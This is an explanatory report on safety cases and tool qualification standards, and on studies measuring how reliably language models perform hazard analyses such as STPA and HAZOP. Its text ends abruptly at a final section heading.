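# Automated Analysis in Engineering and Safety Cases: How Reliable It Is and When to Hand Work Over

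## What a safety case contains and which parts machines now produce

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft write them, as do makers of cars and medical devices. The wider term "assurance case" also covers security, reliability and other properties. In British law, "acceptably safe" means that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Roughly, this means the operator has taken every precaution whose cost is not out of proportion to the risk it removes.

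The organisation responsible for managing a risk is also responsible for the safety case. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), a notice from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, makes the "dutyholder", the organisation responsible for a nuclear site, both author and owner of its case. In practice, contractors do much of the writing. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for military projects, allows a contractor to develop and maintain the case, while one named member of the project keeps ownership of it. A safety committee then reviews the summary report, together with an independent auditor if the project has appointed one, and for many systems a regulator reviews it afterwards. Approving the report does not make any of these reviewers responsible for safety. Assessing a case is also a large job.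 The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *Assessment of Change Safety Cases*, runs to 208 pages and covers only changes to a service.

A case for simple, low-risk equipment may take a few pages. A large one is longer because it gathers the results of other engineering work, which *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (Denney and Pai, 2022) lists as safety analysis, requirements, design and verification. The Ministry of Defence names 22 kinds of document that belong in the body of a case, from committee minutes and trial results to evidence that the tools and methods were adequate. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. A case also grows over time, since it has to follow a plant from early design to decommissioning. ONR's 2026 notice is partly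 a reaction to this growth. The regulator replaced two of its guides with one shorter guide and asked for cases that operators use in running the plant.

### From the plant to the argument

For example, a chemical plant might mix two liquids in a steel vessel, where they react and give off heat and gas. If the pressure rises too high, the vessel may burst. Two identical protection channels guard against this. Each channel has a pressure sensor and a shut-off valve in the feed line, and a short program closes the valve when the sensor reads above a set limit. The two valves are in series, so either can stop the feed alone.

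Work on the safety case begins with a description of the system: the drawings, the recipe, the modes of operation (start-up and cleaning as well as production), and the boundary of what the analysis covers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems*, trace many failures of complex systems to a boundary that included the mechanism and its immediate users but left out the wider organisation.

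The safety case then covers hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm. In this example, the hazard is a pressure above the vessel's limit. Engineers have several methods for hazard analysis, the systematic search for such states and their causes.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), people who know the plant meet to go through it part by part, applying guide words such as "more", "no" or "reverse" to each quantity. For "more pressure" in a vessel, they ask what could raise the pressure, what would happen as a result, and what safeguards are in place.

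Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, starts from a model of who controls what and looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, such as an operator reopening the feed while the vessel is still hot. It suits accidents in which every component works as specified and the harm comes from how the components interact.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table of how each component can fail and what happens as a result. One line for the vessel would record that a sensor can stick at a low reading, in which case its channel never closes the valve.

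A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that produce it. An "and" or an "or" at each branching point shows whether all the failures below it are necessary or one is enough. Engineers can use this structure to compute the probability of the unwanted event.

The tree for the vessel is short. The pressure exceeds the limit if something drives it up and both channels fail, and a channel fails if its sensor or its valve fails. Suppose, using invented figures, that in every 1,000 demands (occasions when the protection has to act), a sensor fails on 4 and a valve on 6. One channel then fails on about 10 demands in 1,000, or one in 100. If the two channels fail independently, both fail on one demand in 100 × 100 = 10,000. With one demand a year, that makes about one overpressure in 10,000 years. Engineers usually calculate risk as the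 severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so they also need an estimate of severity. Identical channels may not fail independently, because one sticky deposit can jam both valves and a programming error in one program is also in the other.

The analysis produces safety requirements, such as how fast each valve must close and how often the plant must test it. Engineers then need evidence that the built system meets them. Testing alone is rarely enough. To be 95% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in N, an engineer needs about 3N independent tests without a failure, or about 30,000 for the vessel. Bloomfield and Rushby put the usual target for the most critical computer-controlled systems at less than one failure in a billion demands, which would take about three billion tests. Engineers therefore also have to rely on an understanding of how the system works, and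 write down why that understanding justifies confidence.

That written reasoning is the argument. ONR expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, though it prescribes no notation for it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Many engineers draw the trail in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses rectangles for claims, parallelograms for the reasoning that splits a claim into smaller ones, circles for references to evidence, and other symbols for context and assumptions. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true.

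In words, the vessel's case looks like this:

- Top claim: during production, the risk that overpressure bursts the vessel is as low as reasonably practicable.
- Sub-claim 1: the engineers have identified every credible cause of overpressure. Evidence: the HAZOP record, the FMEA of the two channels, and incident reports from similar vessels.
- Sub-claim 2: for each identified cause, closing one valve stops the rise in time, and both channels fail together on no more than one demand in 10,000. Evidence: a simulation of the pressure after a valve closes, the fault tree with its failure data, and a proof that the program commands the valve to close whenever the reading passes the limit.
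- Sub-claim 3: the channels in the plant match the design that the engineers analysed, and they stay that way. Evidence: commissioning tests, records of the regular valve tests, and the log of changes to the plant.

### Tools that calculate, prove and write

Machines have a hand in much of this evidence, and the useful way to sort them is by what comes out.

Simulators and probability programs calculate. Given a model of the vessel and its reaction, a simulator computes the pressure second by second, and a fault-tree program turns the tree and the failure data into a probability. A wrong answer from either is a number that looks like any other number. The one in 10,000 above is an example: the multiplication is correct, and the result is still far too low if a shared cause can disable both channels. The error lies in the model, and someone who checks only the arithmetic will not find it.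 (A simulator can also compute badly, for instance when its time steps are too coarse.)

Model checkers and proof checkers are tools for proving claims. A model checker searches every state that a model of the program can reach, and either finds none that breaks a stated property or returns a sequence of steps that leads to one. A proof checker accepts a finished proof only if every step follows by the rules. These tools can have faults, but the more instructive error is a valid proof of the wrong statement. For example, the proof listed under sub-claim 2 is about the sensor reading, but the hazard is the pressure. If the sensor sticks at a low value, the program still satisfies the property and the valve stays open.

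Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write text on request, can draft a hazard table, a set of requirements or the whole argument. Machine drafting of safety cases predates these models. *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Pohl, 2011) described such work for NASA. But a single tool can now attempt a wider range of text. When a language model is wrong, it produces a fluent but false sentence, perhaps citing a test that nobody ran, or a well-organised table with a line missing. Yu and colleagues had four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review assurance cases, and found invented content as well as comments too general to be useful.

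In practice, these kinds of automated analysis are combined, and an error from one can look different in the output of another. If a language model drafts the fault tree and leaves out a branch, the probability program will calculate correctly from the incomplete tree and return a precise figure, which may look more trustworthy than the draft.

Regulators have begun to ask about the use of artificial intelligence in safety cases. ONR's current guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, expects a case to be open about where and how it was used, for example in drafting text, compiling arguments and safety analysis. The guide leaves the dutyholder responsible for making sure that the material suits its purpose. Some industries go further and demand tool qualification, the evidence that a standard requires before anyone may rely on a tool's output without a full independent check. Here, "handover"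 means letting the output stand without a person redoing or fully checking the work.

### Omission and commission

An error of commission asserts something false and lowers a tool's precision, which is the share of its findings that are real. An error of omission leaves out something that matters and lowers the tool's recall, which is the share of the real items that it finds.

Suppose the vessel has 10 real causes of overpressure and a tool lists 12, of which 8 are real. Its precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. An engineer who knows the plant can strike out a false entry in a minute, such as backflow from a drain line that this vessel does not have. The 2 missing causes are harder to catch because they do not appear on the list. Anyone able to judge the entries can work out precision from the tool's list, but calculating recall also requires a complete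 list of real causes from another source, which nobody has on a real project.

Suppose one of the missing causes is a loss of cooling. The liquids already in the vessel keep reacting and heating up after both valves have closed, so the protection does not help. Only sub-claim 1 is false. Sub-claim 2 remains true because it covers only "each identified cause". The simulation, the fault tree and the requirements are all based on the same list of causes, so a reviewer who checks them for consistency will find no discrepancy. Loss of cooling is a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. To raise it, a reviewer has to think of it without any prompt from the document.

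Engineers can mark this weak point in GSN as an assumption, which is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. In SCSC's introductory example, the argument that a system is safe because its designers have dealt with all hazards carries the assumption that "all credible hazards have been identified". This is honest, but it puts the most doubtful step of the argument in a small oval at the side of the diagram. The vessel's safety case therefore makes completeness a claim, which somebody has to support with evidence.

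People made omissions of this sort long before language models. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft was lost over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and 14 service personnel died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, recalled in a 2017 speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, that the outsourced safety case had produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe but had missed obvious risks. He thought such documents had become dangerous in themselves because they gave readers a false sense of security. Automated drafting could well make this worse, because it produces long, orderly text with little effort and because readers of machine output are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid reports and overlook what it leaves out.

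Some of the faults on Haddon-Cave's list, which ONR reprints for its inspectors, concern who took part in the work. Consultants wrote safety cases for aircraft they might never have seen. Operators and maintainers, who knew the aircraft best, contributed little or nothing, and those at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, did not even know the original safety case existed.

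## Deciding how much checking a tool's output needs

How thoroughly engineers need to check a tool's output on a given job depends on what could happen if the output were wrong and whether anyone would notice in time. Three widely used standards assign grades based on these two factors. Their committees had compilers, code generators and test programs in mind, and the grades fit language models less well.

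### How the standards grade tools

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers tools in Part 8, clause 11. A project first rates the tool impact (TI). It may choose TI1 only if it can argue that a malfunction of the tool could neither put an error into the product nor let one through undetected. Otherwise, the tool is rated TI2. The project then rates tool error detection (TD), which is its confidence that it would prevent or catch a wrong output. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium, and TD3 means anything lower. TI and TD together determine the tool confidence level (TCL), as the chip maker Renesas explains.

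| | TD1 (high) | TD2 (medium) | TD3 (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 (no impact possible) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 (impact possible) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A use at TCL1 needs no qualification. The level applies to a particular use of a tool, and a project can lower it without changing the tool. If a reliable independent check moves a use from TD3 to TD1, its level drops from TCL3 to TCL1.

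Aviation has a separate document for tools, DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe). The US regulator recognised it in the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), together with DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on how critical the software is, from level A (a failure could be catastrophic) down to level D, and on which of three criteria the tool meets:

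- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool could fail to detect an error, and the project also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing other work.
- Criterion 3: the tool could fail to detect an error, and the project claims nothing beyond the check that the tool automates.

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, gives the reason for separating the last two. DO-178C relies on several layers of verification, and a criterion 2 claim removes one of them. A program that checks source code against a coding standard meets criterion 3. If the project also skips some tests because the program found nothing, criterion 2 applies. LDRA and Rapita Systems, two vendors of test tools, publish the same matrix:

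| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 (could insert an error) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 (could miss an error, and other work is dropped) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 (could miss an error, nothing else claimed) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The levels differ greatly in effort, and most tools are TQL-5. A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool 14, according to *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies behind DO-330.

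IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts development tools into three classes. European standards for railway software use the same classes.

- T1: the output cannot contribute to the executable code, directly or indirectly. Examples are a text editor or a requirements tool that generates no code.
- T2: the tool supports testing or verification. It can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one in the code.
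- T3: the output can contribute to the executable code, as a compiler's does.

T2 and T3 tools need documentation that defines their behaviour, and T3 tools also need evidence that they conform to it. The ISO and IEC entries above are paraphrases, so a project has to classify its tools against the standards' own wording. The numbering is easy to misread across industries because TCL3 and T3 are the most demanding grades, while the most demanding grade in aviation is TQL-1.

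### One language model, three uses

Suppose the engineers of the reaction vessel use the same language model for three jobs. Grading the jobs under each scheme shows how the schemes differ, although engineers at a chemical plant would not apply the car or aircraft standard, and DO-330 does not cover hazard analysis.

In the first job, the engineers have written the FMEA of the two protection channels in a spreadsheet, and the model puts it into the project's template. The model could drop the line about a sensor that sticks low, or change 4 failures per 1,000 demands to 0.4, so the impact is TI2. A short script can compare every line and number with the spreadsheet, which justifies TD1 and brings the use to TCL1. The project now relies on the script, but engineers can completely specify and test a few lines of ordinary code.

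The task also has to stay limited to formatting. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, counts formatting and template filling as auxiliary tasks that leave the safety reasoning to people, but allows for errors at the boundary between the two. A model that merges two lines because they look like duplicates has crossed that boundary, since failures with similar descriptions can have different effects.

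In the second job, the model proposes causes of overpressure and leaves out loss of cooling. If a team has already done a full HAZOP and uses the model's list only to look for additions, the team loses nothing by the omission, and TCL1 is defensible. If the engineers skip the HAZOP and only review the model's list, they have no reliable way to notice the omission, which puts the use at TD3 and TCL3.

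For the third job, suppose that loss of cooling is on the list and the designers have added a tank that the vessel can empty into in an emergency. The model reads the design documents and test records and marks the hazard "closed". But the test may have used cold water, which flows quite differently from a hot, foaming mixture. A wrong "closed" is one word in a column, and nobody plans to look for more evidence after it is entered. The job is therefore rated TI2 and TD3, which gives TCL3. If an engineer reads the same records before closing the hazard, the rating falls to TCL1, but the model then saves little more than the time needed to find the documents.

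| Use of the model | ISO 26262 | DO-330, by analogy | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats the table; a script compares the result | TCL1 | No qualification | T1 |
| Proposes hazards in addition to a full HAZOP | TCL1 | No qualification | T1 |
| Proposes hazards in place of a HAZOP | TCL3 | Criterion 3 | T1, read literally |
| Closes a hazard with no further review | TCL3 | Criterion 2 | T2 |

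The schemes disagree most about the third row. Replacing the HAZOP gets the top grade under ISO 26262, the car standard, while criterion 3 always leads to the lightest aviation level and T1 requires no evidence about the tool. The two lighter grades make sense for software tools, because later tests can still catch what a code checker misses. Later work can't catch a missing hazard in the same way, because it all starts from the hazard list. For work this early in a safety case, the ISO 26262 questions are the better guide in any industry.

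### Verifying the output or qualifying the tool

A project that relies on a tool can either verify each output or qualify the tool. The Forum for Aeronautical Software sets out when verification is enough. If a tool could insert an error, someone has to verify its output independently of the tool. If it could only miss an error, the verification must also confirm the activity that the tool replaces.

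That second condition determines how much work a language model can save. An engineer can read and judge a drafted requirement in less time than it takes to write one. But to check a list of hazards for omissions, someone has to search for hazards again, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Verification therefore takes less effort for errors of commission than for omissions.

Code suits this route because a project can run it. In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2026) built an automatic pipeline that checks each piece of generated code before a person reviews it. The pipeline is meant to reduce the reviewers' effort, not to replace their review. They tried it on six models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-r1 and CodeLlama, with four safety-related programming tasks, and compiled a catalogue of the most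 frequent faults for reviewers.

Verifying outputs requires no knowledge of how the tool works, and the same approach can be used when the tool's version changes. But the checking must be repeated for every output, and the project needs a record of which entries came from the tool and who checked them. Without that record, unchecked text will get mixed in with checked text.

Qualifying a tool takes more work at the start but less per use than checking each output. Suppose that checking one output takes 20 hours and qualifying the tool takes 300. Qualification saves time after 15 uses, provided the tool hasn't changed by then. Qualification therefore suits a stable tool with a narrow function, such as a code generator that a manufacturer uses for years. Even in aviation, projects often prefer to verify the output. According to the Forum, they typically leave the compiler unqualified because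 tests of the finished software verify the compiler's output.

### Where the usual means of qualification break down

ISO 26262 offers four methods for qualifying a tool whose use is rated TCL2 or TCL3: confidence from earlier use, evaluation of how the developer built the tool, validation of the tool, and development to a safety standard. At TCL3, it favours the first two for functions in its two lower grades of risk and the last two for those in the higher grades. The other standards use much the same kinds of evidence.

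Confidence from use, or service history, depends on the tool staying the same. Earlier users must also have used it for the same purpose, under similar conditions, and recorded malfunctions systematically. If a vendor replaces the model behind a service, the history describes a different tool. A project can sometimes stay on one version, but only while the vendor offers it. Even then, the history may not show omissions, because users report only the errors they notice. If nobody complains about a thousand hazard lists, the model may have missed nothing, or users may not have found what it missed.

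Validation means testing the tool against requirements in the setting where the project will use it. Pothon notes that the user's requirements need to cover only the functions that the project uses, which makes a general-purpose model easier to validate. A tool whose output varies between runs can still be tested, but one pass on each input proves little, so the tests have to estimate a failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100 takes about 300 independent tests without a failure. The inputs have to resemble the real work, someone has to know the right answers, and the project has to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

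For formatting, all of this is feasible, since a program can generate the test tables and mark the results. For hazards it is much harder, because marking the results requires a complete list of the hazards. A later section covers how to estimate a miss rate without one. Some users run a model on their own machines with its random settings fixed, so that the same input gives the same output. This makes a test repeatable, but it gives no assurance about a differently worded input, and two engineers rarely describe a vessel in the same words.

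The two methods that look at development fail mainly because there is no specification. Pothon explains that at TQL-4 the tool's requirements must describe everything it does, and the developer must verify the tool against them. Nobody can write such a description for a model that will attempt almost any request. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists the lack of a prior specification among the obstacles to verifying AI systems, along with unpredictability and drift. The Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that from TQL-4 upwards the developer must also qualify the tools used to build or verify the tool, unless someone verifies those tools' output.

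TQL-5 looks like a way round this because it requires no evidence about how the developer built the tool. A language model with one narrow checking job could fit this level, but it would be hard to show by testing that it does the job reliably. Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, doubts in the talk *AI-Based Tooling* that approximate, probabilistic results suit a qualification process built on predictability. Charrier also asks whether anyone can estimate a model's false positives and false negatives, and concludes that a person has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. Siddique goes further and argues that projects should qualify the whole workflow, including the people, instead of the tool.

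### Standards and authorities in 2025 and 2026

TR 5469 goes further than anything else the international committees for AI and functional safety have published. It is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. Its example scheme combines a usage level with a technology class. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI used only during development. B1 applies if the function under development can make decisions automatically, as the vessel's valve program does, and B2 applies if it cannot. Class I technology can follow existing safety standards, and Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition states that no suitable set of properties and methods is known. It places deep learning models in Class II or III, so a language model that proposes hazards could well fall in Class III.

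The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is a technical specification and will contain requirements. It entered the work programme in May 2024. The entry for Part 1 from DIN, the German standards body, titled *Artificial intelligence*, includes in the scope the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. Annex C of Part 1 covers the classification and qualification of AI tools. In June 2026, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, still described the document as a draft. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains the examples, had closed on 11 April. A project can prepare for Annex C but cannot yet claim conformity with it.

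Aviation has the clearest official position. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, applied the familiar rule to AI-based tools. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA also warned that having a human "in the loop" is not enough in itself, so signing a page of generated text would hardly count as full verification. The principle is settled, but the detailed guidance is still being developed. Consultation on the agency's latest AI concept paper ended only in August, and ELISA listed the industry standard for AI in aircraft systems, ED-324/ARP6983, for publication at the end of 2026.

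In the car industry, standards committees are doing this work. ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, requires confidence in the tools used to develop AI. Model Engineering Solutions, a vendor, considers clause 11 of ISO 26262 Part 8 suitable for establishing that confidence. The responsible ISO working group also has a subgroup on evaluating and qualifying AI-based tools, according to a speaker's biography published by SCSC.

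NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in the agency's software handbook, is more restrictive about AI in general. It recommends that projects not use AI for safety-critical purposes unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case for the AI. It encourages assurance staff to use AI tools to find defects, but they must validate both how they use the tool and its output.

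## Finding hazards with a language model

A language model can list a plant's hazards in seconds, but a list produced from a single request is hard to use in a safety case. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, reports that such lists often have an inconsistent structure and are hard to trace. Most researchers therefore make the model follow an established method, usually STPA or HAZOP, and have a person or a program intervene between stages.

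### STPA with a language model

STPA has four steps. For the reaction vessel, they look like this:

1. Define the losses to avoid and the hazards that can lead to them. One loss is an injured worker, and the hazard is a pressure above the vessel's limit.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls the process, by which actions and with what feedback. The operator opens and closes the feed, the protection programs close the valves, and both rely on pressure readings.
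3. Look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because it is missing, because it happens in the wrong circumstances, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it stops too soon or goes on too long.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could come about or why a correct one might not work. For example, a sensor sticks at a low reading, so the program never closes the valve.

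The last two steps involve the most writing. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They leave the first two steps to engineers and use GPT-4o for the others. In step 3, the model receives an image of the control structure, the losses and hazards, a short definition of an unsafe control action, a few examples, and the number of entries to write. It returns one entry per line, each linked to a hazard. For an aircraft's wheel brakes, one entry was that the automatic brake controller fails to brake during an emergency landing. An engineer deletes wrong entries and adds missing ones, and the corrected list goes into the prompt for step 4.

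Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, gave the model more of the work. They used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails, starting with the people and organisations that the app affects. For 20 of these, the analysis produced 145 losses and then 1,159 hazards, in a few minutes and for less than two dollars. The model then merged similar hazards into 50, while a person supervised how broad each group became. Merging can hide differences between hazards. One of the 50 covers both trails in ecologically sensitive areas, where the harm falls on nature, and trails in hazardous conditions, where it falls on hikers. This position paper does not measure the quality of the list.

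### HAZOP with a language model

A HAZOP starts from the piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing that shows the plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments and how they connect. The team divides the diagram into parts, states what each part should do, and then applies the guide words. A language model drafting the worksheet receives the diagram, the purpose of the part and the guide word, and returns a row with causes, consequences and safeguards. A person should check the division into parts before the model fills any rows, because the model won't apply guide words to a pipe that was left out of every part. The team then reviews the rows.

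Researchers have tried both staged and fully automatic HAZOP with language models. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) divided the task into several prompts with worked examples for a portable water production system, to support the early part of a study. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same diagram and one standard prompt. Each model produced worksheets dozens of pages long without human help.

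### Enumeration by construction

If a prompt asks for 50 unsafe control actions, the model may skip some of the system's control actions. A program can instead determine which ones the model must cover. In the STPA tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. The program then creates four slots for every control action of every controller, one for each type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why that type does not apply. For every unsafe action, the program creates another slot for a safety constraint, a requirement that would prevent it.

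If the vessel's control structure has six control actions, the program creates 24 slots. The four for "the protection program closes the feed valve" might come back like this:

| Type of unsafe action | Entry from the model (invented) |
|---|---|
| Missing | The program does not close the valve because the sensor has stuck at a low reading |
| In the wrong circumstances | Not applicable: closing the feed cannot raise the pressure |
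| Too early, too late or out of order | The valve closes after enough liquid has entered to take the pressure over the limit |
| Stops too soon or goes on too long | The valve reopens when the pressure dips, while the vessel is still hot |

The "not applicable" may be wrong, even though it looks reasonable. Unreacted liquid may have built up in the vessel, with the cold feed absorbing part of the heat. In that case, closing the valve removes some cooling while the reaction continues. The program ensures that every slot has an entry, but the model still supplies the content, so an engineer has to read the "not applicable" entries as carefully as the others. Some of them may not be judgements. When DeepSeek-V3 returned eight cut-off answers in tests of the tool, the program recorded those slots as "not applicable" and noted the failure in its log.

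The control structure is a bigger weakness, because the method guarantees coverage only of what that structure includes. If a technician in another building sets the flow of cooling water but is missing from the control structure, the program creates no slot for "reduces the cooling flow", and the finished table still looks complete.

Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on three systems: emergency braking for cars, an infusion pump, and automatic landing for a drone. They reported between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. These numbers appear to count all slots, including those marked "not applicable", since the totals over the three systems are all multiples of four and exceed the number of constraints. If so, dividing by four gives the size of each model's control structure.

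| Model | Control actions per system (slots ÷ 4) | Slots per system | Constraints per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 45 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 63 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 101 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46 | 183 | 177 |

On this reading, the number of control actions the models identified from the same descriptions differed by a factor of four before the enumeration began. More control actions are not necessarily better, because a model can split one action into several, and no safety engineer judged which control structures were right. But an engineer who uses such a tool should check the control structure first. Adding a missing controller there creates a set of new slots, whereas someone reading a table of 183 entries is unlikely to notice that the controller is missing.

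The tool also runs automatic checks on the finished text. It flags vague words such as "adequate", compares cited standards with a reference list, and blocks the PDF version until the errors are fixed or an engineer records a reason for overriding them. These checks catch badly written entries and some invented references. But a precise, well-formatted entry about a hazard that the vessel does not have would pass.

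### How many of the proposed hazards are sound

In early experiments, language models produced useful output that needed a lot of correction. Siddique reports that 64% of the responses in Diemert and Weber's 2023 study contained useful information, while Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that less than half of the study's output was correct. These figures may not conflict, because a partly wrong response can still contain useful information. Siddique also cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues, in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote.

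Other groups reached similar conclusions about working without experts. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, applied STPA with ChatGPT to emergency braking and electricity demand management. They concluded that ChatGPT may not be reliable enough to use without human intervention. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, automated as much of the hazard analysis for autonomous vehicles as they could and still considered expert review crucial. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini work on their own to carry out STPA and apply a method that studies how everyday variations in work combine. ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive, but both models' analyses had weaknesses.

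Raeisdanaei and colleagues report much higher rates for GPT-4o. They used it to generate 50 unsafe control actions for the aircraft brakes. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. The annotators also rated 49 of 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

The second result is much weaker than it looks. The prompt's hazard list mixed the aircraft's hazards with examples from other systems in the STPA Handbook, including a satellite and a nuclear plant. The model linked 22 of its 50 scenarios to hazards from those other systems. In one, a satellite communication error causes a loss of scientific data, which has nothing to do with wheel brakes. The annotators rated all 22 as correct and useful, although the paper defines an incorrect scenario as one that does not pertain to the system. Without them, the count falls from 49 to 27 out of 50.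 Some of the remaining scenarios, such as a structural failure of the wing, concern the aircraft but not its brakes. The unsafe control actions did not have this problem, probably because each had to include a control action from the diagram.

The same study tested whether the model can link hazards to losses, a clerical job that takes engineers a lot of time. Across 75 pairs from five systems, GPT-4o found every link listed in the Handbook (100% recall), and its precision ranged from 50% to 100%. Some of the apparent false links were reasonable but missing from the Handbook, such as one between exposing a bystander to radiation and physical injury. The Handbook is public and may have been in the model's training data, so the rates could be lower on a private design.

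For HAZOP, Lee and colleagues compared worksheets from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% on a measure of similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid. (Siddique quotes this range but attributes it to Qi and colleagues.) Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which 6 to 13 would be valid at those rates. A worksheet can evidently use the right terms and layout even when most of its scenarios are invalid, so a similarity score doesn't measure what share of the rows an engineer would keep.

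These are mainly measures of precision, which a tool could raise by writing fewer, more cautious entries. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) looked at completeness, comparing generated hazard analyses and safety goals with those of experienced engineers. The study recommends the models as an aid to engineers, particularly for documentation and traceability, not as a replacement.

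### Models of 2026 on hazards in cars

The experiments above used older models. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The test cases came from a collection of 3,000 that certified engineers had produced in industrial workshops. All concern one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force when it should not. Each case gives the driving situation, including the road, weather, speeds and distances. The model has to describe the hazardous event and who is at risk, and then rate the risk.

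Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored the descriptions against the engineers' versions. On a sample of 180 outputs, its scores correlated well with certified engineers' scores (0.81 to 0.95). On a scale from 0 to 1, most models scored above 0.9 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for describing how the given situation leads to the accident was 0.2. Wu and colleagues describe the hazard narratives as often plausible. If they are right, these scores imply that a narrative can be plausible and still lack most of what the engineers wrote about the situation.

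The risk ratings were also weak. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm. A fixed table converts these ratings into a safety level, from QM (ordinary quality management is enough) through A to D, the strictest. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached an F1 score of 0.26 for assigning the safety level. F1 combines precision and recall, and Wu and colleagues averaged it over the levels so that rare ones count as much as common ones. A program with a few fixed rules scored 0.17, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

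Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of cases they rated as QM, among those that engineers had placed at levels A to C, from 15% to 41%. For level C, the highest in the collection, the share rose from 11% to 39%. These are errors in the dangerous direction, because a QM rating removes the special safety requirements that would otherwise apply. Written reasoning may also make a wrong rating look better justified to a reviewer.

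*SAFARI* covers only one malfunction, which the models received in their input. The results therefore show how well newer models describe and rate a known danger, but not how many unknown ones they would find.

### An STPA tool that analyses itself

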